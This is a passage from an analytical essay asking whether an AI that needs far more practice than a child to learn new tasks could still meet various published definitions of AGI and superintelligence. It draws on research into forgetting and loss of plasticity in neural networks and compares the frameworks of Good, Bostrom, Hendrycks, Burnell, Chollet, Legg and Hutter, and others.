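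Later tests of the memory method show that it reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on medical exam questions. The memory method raised the model's score by 2.5 percentage points and changed its results on two tests of forgetting by only about one point. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but caused clear forgetting. The trade-off also varies with the task. In some experiments in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), full fine-tuning taught the model little and still severely damaged its reasoning.

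Rehearsing old material alongside the new also reduces forgetting, but Lin and colleagues object that the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more. A system that rehearses might therefore learn a new task from few examples and keep all its old skills, yet still be slow when speed is measured by the computation required.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity, which matters even if the network doesn't need to remember earlier tasks. Psychologists described it around 2000, and Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in modern networks in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. In the early tasks, it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as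 a linear network, which is far simpler, and with some training settings it did worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the network must have become worse at learning.

Learning can also fail when the task stays the same. In another experiment, a simulated ant practised walking under constant conditions. It improved for about three million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time.

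Dohare and colleagues also found that keeping the weights small helped, and that resetting a few of the network's least-used units to fresh random values throughout training worked best. Networks trained with these resets seemed to keep their plasticity indefinitely, so losing it isn't inherent in neural networks.

In 2024 the team considered a systematic study of large language models impossible, because one training run could cost millions of dollars. Hernandez-Garcia later studied smaller ones with Figliolia and Millidge, two colleagues at the AI company Zyphra. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), they trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens of each. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its predictions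 improved. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

The larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because they had learned something useful from the other languages, as one would expect if broad training produces faster learners. But with enough training, every model became worse at learning it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language can't fully explain the decline.

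From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

*T* = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *P*<sup>0.8269</sup>

Here *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training, and *P* is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Because the exponent is less than 1, a model twice as large trains on only about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

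For a model as large as the biggest K2, with about 379 billion parameters, the same formula would put this loss of plasticity at roughly 240 trillion tokens, far more than the 15.1 trillion used in its pretraining. This extrapolation is only a hint, because the model is more than a thousand times larger than any in the experiment. But if the estimate is even roughly right, today's largest models stop training long before they lose plasticity in this way.

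Earlier results on larger models fit the formula, although they may involve a different process. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was more than 2% worse on several standard tests. A seven-billion-parameter model did not show this effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to forgetting, since longer pretraining makes a model's existing skills easier to lose when its weights change. Forgetting and loss of plasticity can be hard to tell apart in practice.

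A model's current skill can be a misleading guide to what it will be able to learn. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied how strongly training shrinks a model's weights towards zero. For one billion-parameter model with a long pretraining, the standard setting gave the best predictions after pretraining, but a stronger setting gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

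This supports the premise that a machine can be skilled without being good at learning. But Han and colleagues measured how good a model became after fine-tuning, not how many examples it needed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who did measure speed, call the loss of plasticity in their models relatively small. Neither result comes close to the thousandfold difference between the fixed expert and the fast novice. Loss of plasticity is one way long training could produce a skilled but slow learner, but nobody has shown that it produces one as slow as the fixed expert.

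### The comparison with a child

The number of attempts is the best main measure for comparing an AI's learning speed with a child's. Elapsed time depends on how many copies of the AI someone can afford to run, and a child can't be copied. The count should include the attempts of all copies, so 10,000 copies making one attempt each count as 10,000 attempts. The learner should also keep the new skill without losing its old ones, because otherwise a system could pass by learning each task just long enough for a test.

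The system compared with a child should be the same one that scored high on the definition's list of tasks. If a model used notes and search tools for those tasks, it should also have them when it learns a new task. If the developer's training process is counted as part of the system, then what that process learns counts too. But the system would then include a company's staff and data, so it would be odd to compare it with a child.

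The most defensible version of the question is therefore whether a system that outperforms every adult on the listed tasks could need many more attempts than a child to learn a task new to both and stay competent at it without losing other skills. The system and the child may both use everything they already know. By this standard, the fixed expert is a slow learner even when its 10,000 copies finish within the hour.

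## What definitions of superintelligence ask for

Some definitions of superintelligence count only performance on a list of tasks, and Drexler assumed in his criticism that they all do. But others name learning explicitly or set problems that nobody could solve without it. Whether the fixed expert is superintelligent therefore depends on how each definition is worded.

To make learning the only issue, suppose the fixed expert's 1,000 tasks cover every field people work in today, and it beats the best adult at each by a wide margin. If it still fails a definition, the reason must be that it needs 10,000 attempts to learn anything new. The fast novice can't meet any definition of superintelligence, because it scores only 20 on the listed tasks. At its usual rate, it could become competent at all 1,000 in 10,000 hours, the time the fixed expert takes to learn one new task, but superintelligence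 requires much more than competence.

### Surpassing the cleverest person

In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Learning seems to be an intellectual activity. Someone who studies ancient Greek or works out the rules of an unfamiliar game uses her mind as much as someone who proves a theorem. If learning does count, the machine must also surpass the cleverest person at learning, and the fixed expert doesn't meet Good's definition.

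Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion" as a result. His definition covers "all" intellectual activities, so it includes machine design without listing it separately, and it includes learning for the same reason.

Designing machines, Good's own example, is hard to separate from learning, because an engineer who designs a new kind of machine learns from the prototypes that fail. This weakens one possible defense of the fixed expert, which is that Good meant only activities with a product, such as a design or a proof, and that learning just prepares people for them.

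Bostrom's 2014 definition is easier for a slow learner to meet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) restates it as an AI whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". Chemistry and law are domains in the ordinary sense, but learning isn't, because people learn within every domain. The fixed expert outperforms people in chemistry, law and the rest, so it meets the definition if "performance" means the quality of finished work.

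Most people told that a system outperforms all chemists would probably think of the chemistry it does now, and on that reading Drexler was right about Bostrom's definition. But one could also count how quickly a chemist masters a new technique as part of her performance in chemistry, and the fixed expert would then fall short in every domain.

### Outperforming all humans at learning

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" table, which Morris and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023), sorts AI systems by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) reproduces the table and adds a column. A Level 1 system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Systems at Levels 2, 3 and 4 must reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. A Level 5 system "outperforms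 100% of humans".

Morris and colleagues define generality separately. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". (Metacognition usually means monitoring and managing one's own thinking.) They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Level 5 narrow system and ChatGPT as a Level 1 general system. Artificial superintelligence is a general system at Level 5, and none existed when they wrote.

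This definition explicitly requires a superintelligence to outperform every human at learning new skills. If learning is measured by the number of attempts needed, the fixed expert is far worse at it than most people.

The word "like" introduces learning as an example, so a slow learner might still qualify through other metacognitive tasks, such as recognising when its answer is likely to be wrong. But it would be odd to call a system general when it fails the only example in the definition. A more serious problem is that the table gives no unit for learning. With 10,000 copies practising at once, the fixed expert could learn a new skill in an hour, faster than any person. Anyone who wants to apply Level 5 to learning must first choose whether to measure it by attempts or elapsed time.

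The lower levels have a related gap because they rank a system against skilled adults. This makes sense for translation or accounting, but when a skill is new to everyone, there are no skilled adults to compare the system with.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues' definition is much more demanding. It requires superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", and the system has to exceed large groups of experts, not just the best individual. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture available in 2010. The system has to outperform such groups reliably and finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to what was available in 2010 because people with later technology could in principle build a superintelligence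 and have it solve the problem.

Twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 400 million hours, and they would learn as they worked. If the problem were a new disease, they would find out how it spreads, invent methods for studying it and teach one another to use them. The system has one year to do better than they could at the end of those ten. So although the definition doesn't mention learning, some of the problems it covers would require a lot of it.

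The fixed expert might still pass. Suppose the work on the disease requires a laboratory skill that didn't exist before. A single copy practising around the clock would need 417 days to learn it, which is longer than the year allowed. But Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. If 10,000 of them can practise in parallel, they learn the skill in an hour, and 1,000 such skills in a row take about six weeks. If each attempt has to build on the last, however, the copies can't divide the practice among themselves, and the system misses the deadline on the first new skill.

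This definition therefore requires learning but doesn't limit the number of attempts. A system could need a thousand times as many attempts as the fast novice and still count as superintelligent, as long as it had enough copies and the practice could be divided among them.

Genewein and colleagues base their general idea of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Performance means the total reward the agent collects, including while it is still learning. Suppose a new task pays one point for every competent attempt and lasts for 20,000 attempts. The fast novice earns 19,990 points and the fixed expert earns 10,000. If the task lasts for 5,000 attempts, the novice earns 4,990 points and the expert earns none.

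No developer could train a system on every computable task in advance, so its score would depend heavily on how well it learns. But nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues don't apply it literally. They suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". The word "future" brings in tasks that don't exist yet, which no developer could have listed. They also place their superintelligence below the theoretical agent AIXI in data efficiency, so it needn't learn as efficiently as is theoretically possible.

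Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would make virtually no difference to what it could do. The fixed expert does not meet this definition, because people could learn a new task in fewer attempts and do the work while the expert was still practising. They kept their first definition, partly because the stricter one might suggest that people would have no role left.

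### Remembering after two days

Two recent frameworks for AGI treat learning or memory as a separate ability. AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, but a system that can't match people at learning can hardly outperform them at everything.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognitive ability into ten domains using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

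| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (holding information in attention) | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage (keeping new information) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling it fluently and accurately) | 4% | 4% |
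| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in most domains but still scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information continually. In one test, the system meets several invented people, each with details such as a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it has to say which one is the botanist. In another, it learns a cipher and later has to encrypt a message with it. The recall test always takes place in a new session, with external tools such as web search disabled, so a long context window doesn't help.

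Hendrycks and colleagues call a long context window a "contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness. It takes a lot of computation, and they argue it fails for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a real solution might be an added module, such as LoRA, that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so the zeros don't show how newer systems would do.

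The fixed expert might do well on the storage tests. Most of them measure whether a system remembers a fact, a story or a list, and a system can remember facts very well while being slow to learn skills. It would mainly lose marks where it has to learn to do something. New procedures, such as the cipher, account for 1% of the total score.

Another 1%, in the reasoning domain, depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person taking it sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the point, which directly limits how much experience it may use.

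The fixed expert would score 98% if it failed only on these two points, and 89% if it also forgot everything between sessions. It would not be an AGI in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a kind of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage.

A score of 100% would show that a system can pick up small things, such as a cipher or a user's preferences, but not that it learns everything quickly. The same system might need 10,000 attempts to learn a whole trade.

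Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and combining it with their framework also has an odd consequence. If "domains of interest" are subjects such as chemistry, the fixed expert is superintelligent but falls short of AGI. They surely didn't intend this, and could avoid it by counting their ten cognitive domains, including memory storage, as domains of interest.

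### Learning as one of ten faculties

The framework of Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind covers learning more fully. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Although the framework measures what a system can accomplish and not how it does so, learning is still one of the things it measures.

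Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning. Concept formation is picking out what the members of a category have in common. Associative learning is noticing which things occur together, and reinforcement learning is learning from rewards and punishments. Observational learning is learning by watching others, as an apprentice watches a carpenter, and procedural learning is learning by practice. Language learning covers grammar and vocabulary, including those of programming languages. The fixed expert would do worst at procedural learning, since its defining weakness is how much practice it needs.

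Learning is the ability to take in new facts, and memory is the separate ability to keep them. By this division, a model that picks up a task from its prompt and loses it when the session ends has learned the task but not remembered it.

In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that a system "should be able to learn (and retain) new knowledge and skills over time" in order to behave robustly and adapt well. They present this as an aim and set no minimum score for it.

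They would compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. People and systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and the same examples, if there are any. This matters for the fixed expert because if people see ten examples before they start, the system also sees ten, and it is still a beginner at that point.

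The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in the 99th percentile for all ten faculties. It could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that result. The fixed expert might reach that level in most faculties, but it would be near the bottom for at least one kind of learning. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the available tests of learning, so nobody could draw up a complete profile yet.

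The two frameworks also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools in the memory tests, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with whatever is built into it, as long as people get the same tools. A model that keeps notes between sessions might therefore fail a memory test under the first framework and pass it under the second.

### Whether learning is itself a task

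Suppose someone adds this item to the fixed expert's list: "Here are ten scored hands from a card game you have never seen. Score the eleventh." Like other tasks, it has instructions and a right answer. If it counts as a task, a system that beats people at all tasks must also beat them at learning from ten examples, so it can't be a slow learner. If the definition counts only performance on skills the system already has, the fixed expert can still qualify as superintelligent on its scores.

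Some writers evidently didn't think the word "task" clearly covered learning. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines full AGI as a system that can do nearly every intellectual task at least as well as a human expert, "with efficient learning and knowledge transfer". That last phrase would be unnecessary if the tasks already included learning. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book for which Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" also described systems that could learn, in this case to solve problems unknown to them when they were built.

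It is hard to justify leaving tasks that involve learning out of a definition of superintelligence, because they make up much of what people do for a living. A lawyer who answers questions about an unfamiliar contract first has to learn how it defines its terms. A manager who takes over a failing department has to learn for months.

On the other hand, including learning makes the list of tasks endless, because every task adds the tasks of learning it from five examples, from ten, from a hundred, and so on. It also makes "better at all tasks" partly a prediction about what a system could do later, rather than just a description of what it can do now. Someone who wants to know whether a system can design a drug today may reasonably care only about how well it already does that.

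Developers can also train a system for whatever is on a fixed list. If a definition named a particular cipher or card-sorting test, a developer could teach it to the system beforehand, and the system would pass without learning anything during the test. This is why Burnell and colleagues want test tasks that systems haven't seen in training, and why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend trying rephrased questions and similar but distinct ones.

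To test learning, an examiner has to choose the task after training ends. A definition that includes learning can describe how to choose new tasks, but it can't list them all in advance. François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence as efficient learning.

Read literally, a definition that covers "all tasks" or "all intellectual activities" without restriction includes learning, whether or not the writer intended it. A writer who means only performance after learning is finished should say so. Bostrom comes close to doing this by referring to performance in domains.

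### What "virtually all" leaves open

Even if learning counts as a task, a superintelligent system may not have to be good at it. Bostrom's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues require superiority in "virtually all" cases, which allows a few exceptions. Whether learning can be one of them depends on how one counts the cases.

Whether the fixed expert beats people at "virtually all" tasks depends on how the list counts learning, even though the expert's abilities stay the same. If "learn new tasks quickly" is a single item added to the list, the expert is ahead on 1,000 of 1,001 tasks, or 99.9%, which is surely virtually all. If learning is one of ten faculties, the expert is ahead in at most nine, or 90%, which is debatable. If every task is paired with "learn something new in this field", the expert is ahead on 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%, which is not virtually all.

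The word "virtually" presumably allows exceptions so that a system doesn't fail the definition over something minor, such as being bad at telling wines apart by smell. That weakness would hardly affect its performance elsewhere. Slow learning is a poor candidate for an exception because it affects every field in which the work changes, and the gap would grow whenever people took up new work.

The Levels of AGI table also allows exceptions, since it requires only "a wide range" of tasks. But it lists learning as an example of those tasks, so learning can't easily be one of the exceptions.

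### Verdicts

The table below applies each definition to the fixed expert and to a less extreme system, the **near miss**. Like the fixed expert, the near miss beats every adult at the 1,000 tasks, but it needs fewer attempts than any adult, and more than a child, to learn new tasks. Such a system could exist only if children learn something in fewer attempts than adults do.

| Definition | Deciding words or condition | Does the fixed expert pass? | Does the near miss pass? |
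|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | "all the intellectual activities of any man" | No, if learning is an intellectual activity | Yes, if "man" means an adult |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains" | Yes, if performance means finished work | Yes, on the same reading |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | "outperforms 100% of humans", including at learning new skills | No, if attempts are the measure | No, if attempts are the measure |
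| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | outperforms tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time | Only if enough copies can practise in parallel | Probably, with enough copies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | 100% across ten domains, including memory storage | No, it scores about 89% to 98% | Yes, if it also keeps what it learns |
| Burnell and colleagues, top profile | 99th percentile of adults in all ten faculties | No, it fails on learning | Yes, if it also keeps what it learns |

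The last column shows how much depends on the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues leave children out because real work draws on knowledge and abilities that usually don't fully develop until adulthood. Hendrycks and colleagues also use an adult as the standard. A system could therefore satisfy either framework and still learn some things more slowly than a seven-year-old. Of the six definitions, only Level 5 clearly rules this out, because "100% of humans" includes seven-year-olds.

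## Definitions that measure learning instead of skill

The definitions so far either leave learning out or treat it as one ability among many. Some researchers instead define intelligence as the ability to learn. By their definition, the fixed expert is hardly intelligent, however well it scores on its 1,000 tasks, and the fast novice is far more intelligent.

### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability they could have used to learn something else. A developer can give a machine the same skill without that ability.

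One way to give a system skill is to build the knowledge in. Engineers designed Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to play chess, and their methods carried over only to similar board games. Another way is to supply more practice than any person could get. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

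Chollet describes both methods as "buying" skill. His extreme case is a program like Block's table of stored conversations, except that it looks up the most similar case when it has no exact match. Since a video game can generate unlimited practice, such a program could eventually master any game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its records.

Chollet treats skill as a product and intelligence as the process that creates it. If an engineer works out how to solve a certain kind of IQ question and writes a program that does it, the intelligence is the engineer's. The program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. But Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to perform a particular task. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays may not care how the software became good at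 it.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

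The value of a task is how much the evaluator cares about it. Someone measuring human-like intelligence, for example, would give no value to tasks that don't matter to people. Skill is the average score on new cases after training. Chollet compares two learners by how efficiently each reaches the same set level of skill.

The other three terms are amounts of information, which he measures by the length of computer programs. For each task, the solution is the shortest program that reaches the required skill. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already contains. Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives during training, also measured as a share of the solution. Repeated information keeps counting until the learner absorbs it, so a slow learner that has to see the same thing many times builds up a large total.

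Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the learner's starting state and the shortest program that fits all the training cases. Suppose the training cases are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A very short rule that fits both is that only positive numbers are "true". If the next case is −0.1, labelled "true", the rule fails, so the learner needed more than the shortest program that fits its training cases.

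Suppose that two learners, A and B, take up a new card game. The shortest program that plays it well enough is 100 bits (zeros and ones) long, and each learner starts with 20 of those bits because it can already count and compare cards. Each game provides up to 8 of the bits that a learner still lacks. A absorbs all 8 and reaches the required skill in 10 games, while B absorbs 0.8 of a bit per game and needs 100. Both end up with a skill of 80 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5.

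A's experience is 10 × 8 = 80 bits, or 0.8 times the length of the solution. B's would be 800 bits, but in its last few games it has fewer than 8 bits left to learn, so the total is 764 bits, or about 7.6 times the length of the solution. A third learner, C, starts with 95 of the 100 bits because its developer built them in, and it learns the remaining five in a single game.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
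| Games needed | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 0.05 |
| Skill reached | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Contribution to the score | 40 | about 5 | at most 4 |

A scores almost eight times as high as B. C needs the fewest games but scores lowest, because its developer left it almost nothing to work out. C would rank first by number of attempts, which is the best measure for comparing an AI system with a child. So Chollet's formula and a count of attempts can rank the same learners in opposite orders.

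The fixed expert scores badly under this formula on every task. On the 1,000 listed tasks, it is like C but has nothing left to learn, so those tasks add almost nothing to its score. On a new task, it is like B but worse. If it needed 10,000 games where the fast novice needed 10, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the novice would score about 760 times as high. Running 10,000 copies at once wouldn't help, because the formula counts the information that all the copies receive as experience.

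Chollet offers this definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one, and suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or the risk that learning involves. If time counted for enough, copying would help the expert after all.

### The ARC Prize definition

Chollet also created a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The person or system taking the test has to work out the rule and gets three tries to draw the missing grid for a new case. The original version had 400 training tasks and 600 test tasks, 200 of which stayed private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

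ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the ARC tests, has turned the theory into a definition of AGI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which it considers a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

The definition covers AGI, not superintelligence. Its natural extension is that a superintelligence learns more efficiently than any human. By that definition, a superintelligence could not learn more slowly than a child, at least if "slowly" means needing more experience.

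But the short version sets no level of skill, so taken alone it would count a system as AGI if it learned simple things as efficiently as people do and never got any further. Chollet's rules for a fair comparison prevent this by requiring that both learners be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same level, such as that of a human expert.

### A score that includes the time spent learning

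The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use, depends on learning without listing it as a requirement. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and returns a reward. Their formula is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

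Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in *μ*, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

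Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and think the answer depends on how much time the learner gets. A learner needs experience to solve a hard problem immediately, but may need little intelligence to solve it eventually, because it can try one possibility after another. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. By this reasoning, the fixed expert's high scores show experience, and its eventual success on a new task may show little more than persistence.

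They then had to decide how much an early reward should count compared with a late one. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another earns 0.2 per turn while it explores for 80 turns, then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and is ahead after that, so a slow learner with a higher final skill can earn more in total if the task lasts long enough.

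Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a single time limit by capping the total reward in every environment at 1. Each environment has its own schedule for distributing that total, so how much a slow learner loses depends on how early the rewards come. In one of their examples, the available reward halves every turn. An agent that becomes competent only after ten turns has missed 99.9% of it, so even the fast novice would get almost nothing. If the reward were instead spread evenly over a million turns, the novice would collect 99.999% and the fixed expert 99%.

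The expert's existing skills don't make up for this. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it picks up simple patterns almost anywhere. Contract law and protein design presumably need far longer programs to describe than chess does, so perfect scores on such tasks would hardly affect the fixed expert's total.

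Many people would find it strange to rank a crude learner above a system that outperforms every lawyer and chemist. Legg and Hutter's measure can do so because it gives simple tasks more weight. They base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. They want a measure that favours agents who choose the simpler explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if the principle is sound for choosing between explanations, it doesn't follow that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones.

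Chollet objects to measuring every possible mind on one scale. He thinks that people can only meaningfully measure intelligence on tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms on their own measure, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

### Learning to do any job

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, place definitions of AGI on two axes. The first is whether a system must be able to learn tasks or must do them without learning them first. The second is which tasks count, from anything at all to the important things that people can do.

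Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, favour definitions that measure learning. They argue that the number of possible skills has no limit, so nobody could test a system on all of them, but one can measure how fast it learns a new one. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better if it specialises. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do worse at each task than a specialist.

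They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling human-like intelligence "general" and to using people as the benchmark. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with a computer.

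The fixed expert might satisfy the wording of this definition, since it can learn new tasks and, with enough practice, might exceed people at all of them. It would score badly on speed, but Goldfeder and colleagues set no minimum. They also seem to measure speed by time rather than by the amount of practice, since they call for minimising "adaptation time" and approve of self-play and large-scale simulation, which can involve enormous amounts of practice. With enough copies practising in parallel, the expert would look fast but still be extremely inefficient by Chollet's formula.

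Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, considers the human brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They disagree, arguing that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. By Hassabis's standard, a slow learner can be fully general, because the standard sets no time limit.

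Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described superintelligence in similar terms in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Sutskever said that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to learn, and sending out copies to become programmers and doctors. When Patel summed this up as "a mind which can learn to do every single job", Sutskever agreed.

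This comes very close to calling the fast novice superintelligent. Sutskever also compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said current models are like the first, only more so. The comparison is an intuition about people, not a measurement of models, but it shows why the fixed expert would not impress him. But the second student, unlike the fast novice, is already highly skilled, so the example doesn't show that learning speed is enough without skill.

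### Useless until taught

A hospital that needs a surgeon today can't hire a 15-year-old, however quickly he learns. Similarly, if superintelligence means being able to do things that no person can, a system that learns quickly but can't yet do anything well seems a poor example of it.

Sutskever accepts that his system would need a period of trial and error, which he expects to be part of deploying it. Patel adds that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned. With 1,000 copies, the fast novice could become competent at all 1,000 listed tasks in ten hours. Its lack of skill would then be brief, whereas the fixed expert would have the same trouble with every new task.

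This reply is strong when copies of an AI can practise the work with little expense or risk and then pool what they learn. It is weaker for surgery, where beginners' mistakes injure patients. Chollet suggests measuring "risk efficiency" for such cases. A learner could score badly on this measure because its practice is dangerous, even if it needs little practice.

The reply also assumes that the novice keeps improving. A learner that becomes competent in ten attempts may then stop improving, and never surpass every adult even after a thousand attempts. Goldfeder and colleagues address this by requiring that the system can learn to exceed humans. The stronger versions of these definitions therefore still depend on the skill a system can reach, though not on the skill it has today.

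### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose a language model and a seven-year-old each learn a new card game in five rounds. The model may have read the rules of hundreds of card games, while the child knows two. The child seems to have learned more during those rounds, having started with less relevant knowledge. Measuring how much more would require knowing how much of the solution each started with.

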